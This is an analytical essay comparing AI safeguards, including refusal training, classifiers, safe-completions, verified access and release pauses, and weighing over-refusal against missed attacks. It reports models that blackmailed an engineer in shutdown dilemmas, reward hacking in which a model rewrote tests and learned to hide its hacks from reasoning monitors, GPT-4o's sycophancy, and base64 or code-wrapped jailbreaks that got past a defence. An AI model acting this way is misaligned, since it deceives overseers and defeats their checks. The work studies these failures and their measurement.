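1. State the job that the safeguard has to do.
2. List options that do the job in different ways.
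3. Run the same requests through every option and count both kinds of error, the harmful requests it lets through and the harmless ones it blocks.
4. Have adaptive attackers try to get past each option.
5. Work out who bears each cost.
6. Measure both errors again after release.

### Different ways to do the same job

"Stop people from getting help with biological weapons that they couldn't get elsewhere" is a better statement of a safeguard's job than "Block dangerous questions about biology", which already assumes a method. The broader statement leaves room for options that block nothing. The job may also be unnecessary. Tickner and colleagues give the example of triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient in hand soap that most users may not need because ordinary soap and water work about as well. The patch for the June bypass may also have been unnecessary, since other models could write the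 same exploit demonstration.

A list for a chatbot might include these options:

| Option | How it reduces harm | Main cost | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines requests it judges harmful | Refused legitimate requests | People whose work resembles an attack |
| Safety classifier | A second system blocks requests or sends them to a weaker model | Blocked requests in the safety margin | The same people |
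| Training on safe answers | The model helps but leaves out dangerous detail | Answers too general for expert work | Specialists |
| Verified access | Vetted users meet fewer blocks | Identity checks and waiting | People the programme doesn't admit |
| Monitoring | The developer spots misuse and closes accounts | Less privacy, and some attacks succeed first | All users, and the early victims |
| Delayed release | Nobody gets the model until its safeguards improve | Lost use of the model | Everyone who would have used it |

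Anthropic weighed two of these options for Fable 5. Holding the model back until its biology safeguards were more precise would have delayed it by weeks or months, so the company released it with almost all biology questions blocked. A delay would have kept every user waiting, while the block mostly affected people who work in biology. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that Anthropic was promoting Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery while sending questions about biological and chemical research to an older model.

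Developers also combine safeguards, so it is often fairer to compare whole packages. In May 2025 Anthropic combined classifiers with exemptions for manually vetted users, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and outside firms that searched black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. A package can also shift a burden from one group to another. Under a monitoring system that Anthropic announced in September 2026, business customers keep the records on their own cloud storage and by default do any human review themselves. This protects their privacy, but it gives them more work and makes the safeguard depend partly on how well they do it.

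### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to judge whether a request is harmful. In 2025 OpenAI introduced safe-completions, which train the model to judge whether its answer would be harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a technical question about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, answered one version in full and refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. GPT-5, which was trained with safe-completions, withheld the technical figures when given the version that o3 had answered. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

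This is functional substitution, since the job is to keep dangerous detail out of the answer and refusing is only one way to do it. The model first learns from examples to choose between answering fully, giving general guidance, and declining with a suggestion of something else. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer by

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A clearly dangerous answer has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it might earn 0.1, while a refusal with useful alternatives might earn 0.6. One weakness of multiplying the scores is that an answer with full marks for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety earns 0.7, more than a perfectly safe answer with 0.6 for helpfulness. The model can therefore gain by breaking a rule slightly if that makes the answer more useful.

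Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training, one using refusal training and the other safe-completion training, and compared them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also more useful, by over a point on a four-point scale. But it was slightly less safe than the refusal version on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor.

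People who had not seen OpenAI's rules reached similar conclusions. On 2,000 prompts, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal version 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

An automatic grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to biology prompts, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in its design, training data and general ability, so safe-completions may explain only part of the improvement. In the controlled comparison, the two versions were equally safe on biology prompts, and the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful.

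Safe-completions don't help a licensed firework technician who needs the withheld figures. The helpfulness score understates this loss because it also gives credit for relevant alternatives. The prompts also came from ChatGPT users, not from attackers adapting to the new training, who might split a request for a dangerous procedure into many harmless-looking ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious version that keeps the refusal but steers the model to add an explanation and constructive alternatives. That could make refusals less frustrating, but the model would still withhold the information from the same people.

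### Changing who gets the answer

Verified access can help the technician because it lets the developer give two people different answers to the same request. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how this works at three levels. In its example, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, to check that a repair has worked. At the default level, the model warns the user or offers something safer, such as a program that detects vulnerable versions. At the second level, a vetted defender gets the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but the model still declines to use the exploit on a live website. At the third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group of vetted users, builds the exploit and tries it on a test service.

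OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not more capable. Vetted defenders at the second level still can't get help with stealing credentials, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. OpenAI also requires them to protect their accounts against phishing, which is sensible because an attacker who steals an approved account gets past the vetting.

These examples show that the levels behave differently, but not how well the vetting works. OpenAI gave no figures for how many attackers it approved by mistake, how many defenders it turned away or how long approval took. Without those figures, nobody can compare verified access with a better classifier on both kinds of error.

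Access is also uneven. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, only a set of US organisations could use it, though the company was working with the US government to admit others. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers, but its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. A biologist at a small university outside the US could be a legitimate user and qualify for neither.

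### A single score for both errors

Once a developer has measured both errors, it is tempting to combine them in one number. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, use a weighted average called the trade-off score:

trade-off score = λ × attack success rate + (1 − λ) × over-refusal rate

A lower score is better. The weight λ ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher value gives more importance to stopping attacks. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.5, which weights the two rates equally. The table shows three versions of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, and also gives their scores at λ = 0.8. NPO is a training method meant to make the model unlearn harmful answers.

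| Version | Attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 46.06% | 13.51% | 29.79 | 39.55 |
| NPO | 5.33% | 68.31% | 36.82 | 17.93 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 12.17% | 21.04% | 16.60 | 13.94 |

With equal weights, a model that gives in to nearly half of attacks scores better than one that resists almost all of them. The order reverses when λ exceeds about 0.57. Zhang and colleagues recommend 0.7 to 0.9 for uses such as healthcare, courts and children's products, and 0.3 to 0.5 for tools such as coding assistants, so the ranking of the same two models could depend on the product. Any choice of λ, including 0.5, is a judgement about how much each error matters.

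A safeguard that reduces both successful attacks and refusals of harmless prompts beats the original model at any weight λ. Zhang and colleagues' method did this on Llama 3, cutting successful attacks from 13.71% to 8.61% and refusals of harmless prompts from 40.31% to 25.36%. They had used prompts from OR-Bench in training and tested partly on its hard cases, but refusals also fell sharply on another test, FalseReject. On the third test, PHTest, refusals rose by one percentage point.

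The score also averages over different attacks, which can hide a new weakness. Another defence, labelled RB, cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3 from 13.71% to 5.46%. But attacks written in base64, a simple way of encoding text, succeeded 25.37% of the time against RB, up from 14.63% with no added defence. Attacks that hid the request in code succeeded 31.25% of the time. An adaptive attacker will look for the method that works best, so the highest success rate is a better guide to the danger than the average. Even the highest rate may understate the danger, because these attacks weren't designed specifically to defeat RB.

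### A million requests

Suppose again that 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and that a developer is choosing between (A) a narrow classifier, (B) a wide classifier, and (C) verified access combined with a classifier.

| Option | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Number of harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.5% | 50 | 4,995 |
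| B | 99% | 2% | 10 | 19,980 |
| C | 98% | 0.6% | 20 | 5,994 |

Moving from A to B stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks 14,985 more harmless ones, about 375 for each additional harmful request stopped. Moving from A to C stops 30 more harmful requests and blocks 999 more harmless ones, about 33 for each. Moving from C to B stops only 10 more harmful requests and blocks another 13,986 harmless ones, about 1,399 for each.

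The best option depends on how severe the harm is. Let *v* be the number of blocked harmless requests that together do as much harm as one missed harmful request. A is best if *v* is below about 33, C if it is between 33 and 1,399, and B if it is higher. The value of *v* might be quite low for requests to write fake product reviews, but far above 1,399 for requests that could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer could therefore reasonably choose C for most topics and B for biology.

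The answer also depends on which options the developer listed. If nobody had thought of C, the developer would choose A whenever *v* was below 375 and B whenever it was above. At *v* = 600, it would adopt the wide classifier, which blocks nearly 14,000 more harmless requests than C to stop 10 more harmful ones, a trade that isn't worthwhile by the developer's own standard. At *v* = 100, it would keep the narrow classifier and miss 30 harmful requests that C would have stopped while blocking an acceptable number of harmless ones. Better measurements of A and B would not have corrected either mistake.

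With equal weights, the trade-off scores are 2.75 for A, 1.5 for B and 1.3 for C, so C scores best. But harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so weighting the two rates equally amounts to setting *v* at 999. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, the scores would stay the same but the implied *v* would rise to 9,999. A developer that uses the score without knowing how common attacks are therefore doesn't know what value of *v* it has chosen.

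C's advantage depends on the vetting. If attackers got approved often enough to reduce C's catch rate to 95%, C would stop no more harmful requests than A and block 999 more harmless ones. Every blocked request also counts equally in the totals, although 5,994 blocks spread across the public would do less damage than the same number concentrated on a few hundred hospital security teams.

### How medical-device makers check their safeguards

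ISO 14971, a standard for makers of medical devices, covers much of this procedure. The current edition, the International Organization for Standardization's *Medical devices* (2019), has a clause on "Risks arising from risk control measures". *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) explains that a manufacturer has to check that each measure it adopts doesn't introduce new risks or affect existing ones. For example, an alarm on a drug pump might go off so often that nurses start to ignore it.

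The process has six stages: the manufacturer plans, assesses the risks, controls them, evaluates the overall remaining risk, reviews the work before sale, and keeps collecting information afterwards. To control a risk, it should first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures such as covers or alarms, and rely on warnings only if these steps aren't enough. By that order, California's dropped rule against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals would come first, and its reminder that a chatbot isn't human would be a last resort.

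Evaluating the overall risk matters because several small risks can add up to a large one. Three AI filters might each look acceptable because each blocks only 1% of harmless requests, but if they block different requests, together they block 3%. The manufacturer also has to set its criteria for acceptable risk in the plan, before it evaluates the results. A chatbot developer that fixed λ or *v* in advance would find it harder to adjust the weights to favour the safeguard it already preferred.

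After sale, the manufacturer has to look for problems instead of waiting for reports. Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier shows how an AI developer might do this, and what it might leave out. The company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, retrained it and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests, but it published no miss rate to compare with the 85% fall in fallbacks. Before releasing Fable 5.1, it paid two outside organisations to attack the cybersecurity safeguards and had a third, Gray Swan, run automated attacks. None of this testing found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

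ISO 14971 would need some changes to work for chatbots. It deals mainly with accidents and errors, but deliberate misuse is one of the main hazards for a chatbot. Van Vroonhoven notes that sabotage is usually outside the standard's scope, although a manufacturer may be able to foresee hacking. ISO's guidance on machine learning in medical devices, *Medical devices* (2026), excludes large language models and generative AI. Chatbot developers can still use ISO 14971 voluntarily, since ISO states that it can serve for products other than medical devices.

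### What a comparison can't settle

ISO 14971 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and notes that people value the same risk differently. No test can determine *v* either, but a developer can still check whether the uncertainty affects its choice. If everyone involved puts *v* between 50 and 1,000, C is best in the example and they don't need to agree on a figure. If their estimates run from 500 to 5,000, the choice between B and C depends on whose estimate they accept, and the people whose requests will be blocked should have a say in that decision.

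The number of attackers is also uncertain. Developers can count the requests their systems flag, but not the harmful ones that nobody noticed. If 100 of the million requests were harmful instead of 1,000, a safeguard would block about ten times as many harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped. Moving from A to C would then block about 333 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped. The attackers may also change after release, because people who expected the model to refuse may come back once they hear of a way around the safeguard.

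A comparison can also miss a harm that nobody thought to measure. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, so weighting those tests differently would not have revealed the problem.

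## Where the chemical comparison holds and where fast iteration breaks it

The EU took more than five years to get BPA out of till receipts, whereas OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. If developers can undo their mistakes that quickly, a regrettable substitution in AI may do much less damage than one in chemistry.

That depends partly on the kind of model. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can change it for every user at once. An open-weight model runs on the computer of anyone who has copied it.

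| | Industrial chemical | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect a harm | Often years | Hours to months, if someone measures the right thing | Often longer, because the publisher sees little of how people use it |
| Reversibility | Slow, because factories have to change products | Fast, because the developer can restore an earlier version | The publisher can release a new version but can't withdraw the old one |
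| Persistence | From readily broken down to nearly permanent | The fault ends when the developer corrects it, but its effects may not | As long as anyone keeps a copy |
| Scale of exposure | Grows as products sell | Can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day or two | Depends on how many people adopt it |
| An opponent who adapts | Only manufacturers looking for a legal substitute | Attackers looking for a way past the safeguards | Attackers who can also retrain the model |
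| Who pays | Workers, customers and people living with the pollution | Users whom the model blocks or misleads, and victims of successful attacks | Mostly the victims of attacks |

If a hosted model refuses too much, its users have to wait for the developer to fix it, but users of an open-weight model can retrain it themselves. Xue and colleagues, for example, started from a version of Llama 3 that someone had already retrained to refuse less. If an open-weight model refuses too little, however, the publisher can only release a more cautious version and hope that people switch, which attackers have no reason to do.

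Attackers also make safety evidence go out of date. Rochester and Bolden's 2015 review is still evidence about BPS because the molecule hasn't changed, but a test of a filter is much weaker evidence after a year because attackers have had time to study the filter.

### A penalty on the model's reasoning

A papermaker that switched to BPS could truthfully report that it had stopped using BPA. Training can similarly mislead a developer if it suppresses a sign of the hazard instead of the hazard. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that didn't contribute to any production model.

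The run concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. For instance, a model told to fix a program might rewrite the tests so that the faulty program passes. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to that reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe this as an accident and an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

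Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| How often hacking-related terms appeared | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% figure measures a fall in vocabulary, so the number of shortcuts the model took or openly discussed may have changed by a different amount. The 36.4% is a share of the reward hacks, not of all the model's answers.

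A rough calculation shows how much these distinctions matter. If the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and its hacking grew by 26%, as the features in its solutions did, it would have hacked 126 by the end. The hacks it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the hacks it discussed openly would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A developer who watched for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though silent hacks had roughly quadrupled.

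In a comparable Google run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure made the model less open about its shortcuts, but not that it made the model take more of them, since any training that rewards hacking can teach a model to hack more.

The penalty fails the first of the four questions because the hazard it was meant to reduce increased. It was a failed safety measure that also removed one way to notice the failure.

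Such a loss can go unnoticed for a long time. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

### Training on the test

A developer in a hurry may fix a fault by training the model on cases similar to the ones it failed, which is the closest equivalent in training to a drop-in chemical replacement. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined the effects of such a fix on older Claude models.

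The fault had appeared when Anthropic tested the model on fictional ethical dilemmas. The model had a strong goal and could reach it by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 records of a model declining the unethical option, and its rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

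However, training on such similar cases didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues call such fixes risky because they make misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended) harder to detect without reducing it much in general. After the training, a good score on the dilemmas mostly reflected practice, so the score became less useful as a warning about the model's wider behaviour.

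Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that training on such dilemmas brought the model's blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did.

Kutasov and colleagues also found a better remedy. They trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user, not the model, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. About 3 million tokens of this material improved the test score as much as a set of dilemmas 28 times as large, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the full method, Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without that step, the trained model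 misbehaved on 19% of the tests, compared with about 1% with it.

This is functional substitution, because the goal was to make the model behave well in unforeseen situations, and passing one test was only a sign of that. Kutasov and colleagues still consider training on the test sensible for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak, where the test covers most of the problem.

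The narrow fix left most of the old harm in place and hid it, which may be worse than an obvious failure if the developer then stops looking. It wasn't a regrettable substitution, because the audit showed no new harm. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits, even with better methods, can't yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

Automation may soon make such repairs much faster. Anthropic has tested AI agents on fixing ten alignment failures and sees the results as early signs that automated repair could become practical. It cautions that the evaluations only approximate real misbehaviour, and it didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. If developers judge automated repairs by the same tests the agents are trying to pass, the agents could produce narrow fixes much faster than anyone can audit them.

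### When a safer product gets used more

A safeguard can reduce the harm from each use of a product and still increase the total, if it leads people to use the product more:

total harm = harm per use × number of uses

If a safeguard halves the harm per use but triples the number of uses, total harm rises by 50%. AI safeguards often increase use. For example, Fable 5's broad biology filter let Anthropic release the model sooner.

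Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a philosophy paper, take this idea much further. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. They argue that AI safety measures may work like the chalk, using four premises:

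1. A serious AI failure will happen at some point. They suggest counting an event as a failure if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

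It follows from these premises that we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't object to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Safeguards depend on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable they can be. Destruction doesn't require the precision that near-perfect safety does. Finally, even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, chance would sometimes put danger ahead. A later lapse would be worse because the systems would be stronger.

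The first premise carries a lot of weight. Suppose that without a safety measure a failure is certain and does harm *H*₁. With the measure, there is a chance *q* of a later failure that does greater harm, *H*₂. The measure then reduces expected harm if

*q* × *H*₂ < *H*₁

If the later failure would be ten times as bad, the measure has to bring the chance of failure, *q*, below 10%. That standard is demanding but not absurd. Cappelen and colleagues' premise sets *q* at 1, so no measure of this kind could meet it. Someone who thinks disaster is likely but avoidable doesn't have to accept their conclusion.

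Other critics might accept that safety makes the first failure worse but object to looking only at that failure. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, yet we obviously should. They accept this but doubt that AI is similar, partly because the larger disasters aren't certain, and partly because preventing the small ones could make the large one happen sooner. If AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which will speed up the development of dangerous systems.

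People may also learn from failures, or the benefits of AI may outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues respond to the first point that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too, and to the second that the benefits are too speculative to rely on. Their response about learning seems too quick because, contrary to their first premise, a climber who learns from one fall may not fall the next time.

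The remaining reply is to limit the damage from AI failures instead of preventing them. Cappelen and colleagues think this faces the same limits as prevention, and that some damage, such as deaths, can't be undone. But they accept ordinary measures, such as antiviral drugs for a virus that an AI system is about to spread, provided these don't encourage faster development. They also concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage. The climber will go higher if she has handles to hold, but she can also grab one as she falls, so the handles may be a good idea overall.

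Their third premise is the most useful for judging real safeguards, because its truth depends on the safeguard. A filter that lets a company release a stronger model sooner resembles the chalk, but a rule that delays the model until it meets a standard doesn't, at least directly. Developers don't have to believe that disaster is certain to ask whether a safeguard will lead to wider use of a model.

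The debate about Anthropic already includes a related worry. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argues that a careful company at the front of the field pulls others towards better practices in a "Race to the Top". But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and considers that a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's standards fall well short. Neither essay estimates how much faster AI develops as a result, and the disagreement can't be settled without knowing that.

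### The August update to Fable 5

Anthropic's update to Fable 5's biology filter is the best example in favor of fast iteration. At launch, the filter blocked almost all biology questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests.

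Anthropic could move this quickly because the filter is a classifier separate from Fable 5 and is trained on examples based on written rules, which Anthropic calls the classifier's constitution. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail, produced new examples from them and retrained the classifier, without having to retrain Fable 5.

The update let the model help more with everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means, and with biology lessons and clinical tasks. It kept the block on dual-use subjects such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. Professional biologists therefore still couldn't use Fable 5 for research or drug development, and their requests went to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

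Anthropic says it both narrowed the safety margin and made the classifier better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones. Narrowing the margin can let more dangerous requests through, while a better classifier can reduce both the harmless requests blocked and the dangerous ones allowed.

The 85% drop doesn't show how much each contributed, because it covers all biology fallbacks, rightful and wrongful. Suppose 10 of every 100 fallbacks before the update were for requests that Anthropic still wanted to block. If the new classifier caught all 10, only five of the 15 remaining fallbacks would be wrongful, down from 90. If it caught only seven, eight would be wrongful and it would miss three dangerous requests. Fallbacks would fall by 85% in both cases, and without a published miss rate, nobody outside the company can tell which is closer to what happened.

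Even so, the update corrected a large side effect in about two months, and the model was offline for 18 days of that time. A papermaker could not have changed the coating on receipts already in people's wallets.

### Faults that nobody reports

Users see a notice at every fallback and may well complain, while an attacker who gets past the filter has good reason to keep quiet. A developer that responds quickly to feedback will therefore hear much more about the harmless requests it blocks than about the dangerous ones it misses. If nothing corrects for this, the developer could loosen its filters too far, until a publicised jailbreak prompts it to tighten them again.

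Fast correction works best when a fault annoys users immediately, as over-refusal does. But users like some faults. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in a user trial before its release, and a person who gets confident but wrong support for a bad decision may never find out that it was wrong. Developers have to look for such faults themselves, as chemists have to look for diseases that appear years after exposure to a substance.

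Reversing a change to a model also doesn't reverse its effects. The developer can restore an earlier version in a day, but by then someone may have left a job on the model's advice or used its answer in an attack. A single answer about biological weapons might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A two-month correction is therefore quick for a filter that blocks too much, but it could be far too slow if the filter lets dangerous answers through.

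### Exposure in person-days

Hosted models also reach people much faster than most chemicals, which offsets some of the advantage of quick correction. Suppose that 500 million people use a faulty model for four days, while a harmful chemical reaches 10 million people daily for ten years. The model figures are close to ChatGPT's weekly audience in April 2025 and the length of the GPT-4o episode, although not every weekly user opens the app every day.

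model: 500 million people × 4 days = 2 billion person-days

chemical: 10 million people × 3,650 days = 36.5 billion person-days

The chemical causes about 18 times as much exposure as the model. If nobody corrected the model, its exposure would match the chemical's after 73 days, or after about five weeks with a billion users.

Developers would probably notice a fault like GPT-4o's flattery well before then, because it appeared in ordinary conversations. They might not notice silent reward hacking, or a model becoming slightly less open to valid correction. For faults like these, a model used by hundreds of millions of people could cause as much exposure in a few months as a chemical does in a decade.

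Person-days measure exposure, not harm. A day of mild flattery isn't equivalent to a day of handling a hormone disruptor, and most of the damage may fall on a few people. The calculation shows only that a short period can involve a lot of exposure.

### Frequent changes and hurried tests

The ability to change a model every week also makes it tempting to test each change less. Suppose a developer makes 24 changes a year and each has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault. The chance of at least one such fault during the year is

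1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

If the developer made only two changes a year and tested them well enough to reduce the chance of a fault to 1% each, the chance of at least one fault would be about 2%. But more faults don't necessarily mean more harm. With 24 changes, the developer should expect 1.2 faults a year, and if it corrected each one within four days, users would face fewer than five days of faulty behaviour a year on average.

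The result changes if some faults escape notice. Suppose that the developer fixes nine faults in ten within four days but takes 200 days to notice the tenth. The expected total is then

1.2 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 200) ≈ 28 days a year

About 24 of those days come from faults the developer was slow to notice. Fixing the obvious faults in two days instead of four would save about two days, while noticing the hidden ones in 100 days instead of 200 would save 12. A developer that already corrects faults quickly would therefore gain more from better detection than from faster releases.

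Changes can also interact, as they seem to have done in the GPT-4o update, so testing each one alone isn't enough. The more often a developer changes the model, its filters and its instructions, the more combinations it creates and the less time it has to test them.

Attackers benefit from hurried testing too. Each new filter may contain a weakness that the old one lacked, and attackers can keep looking for it after the developer's testers have moved on to the next version. If a hosted model becomes harder to attack, attackers can switch to an open-weight one.

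### Anthropic's release pause

By late 2026 Anthropic had decided that correcting safeguards after release wasn't enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced in the sequel that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

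*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) also links the slower releases to better testing.

The release pause is separate from a training delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company postponed training its latest model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the delay. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

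The pause makes release wait for better filters, the reverse of the order Anthropic followed with Fable 5. This delays access for everyone who would have used the new models, but it also prevents harms that a later correction couldn't undo. A pause is therefore easier to justify when the risk is biological weapons than when it is over-refusal or flattery.

The pause doesn't stop other companies from releasing models as strong as the ones Anthropic holds back, so it achieves more the longer they take. A developer also needs to know when its filters are good enough to end such a pause. It would need to limit missed attacks as well as wrongful blocks, because it could meet a target for wrongful blocks alone by loosening the filter.

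A pause holds stronger systems back, which seems the opposite of what the climber's chalk does, but it could also help a company build them. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that investors were rewarding caution. If they were, the pause could make it cheaper for Anthropic to raise money for its next, more powerful model. Cappelen and colleagues describe this route from safety to faster progress.
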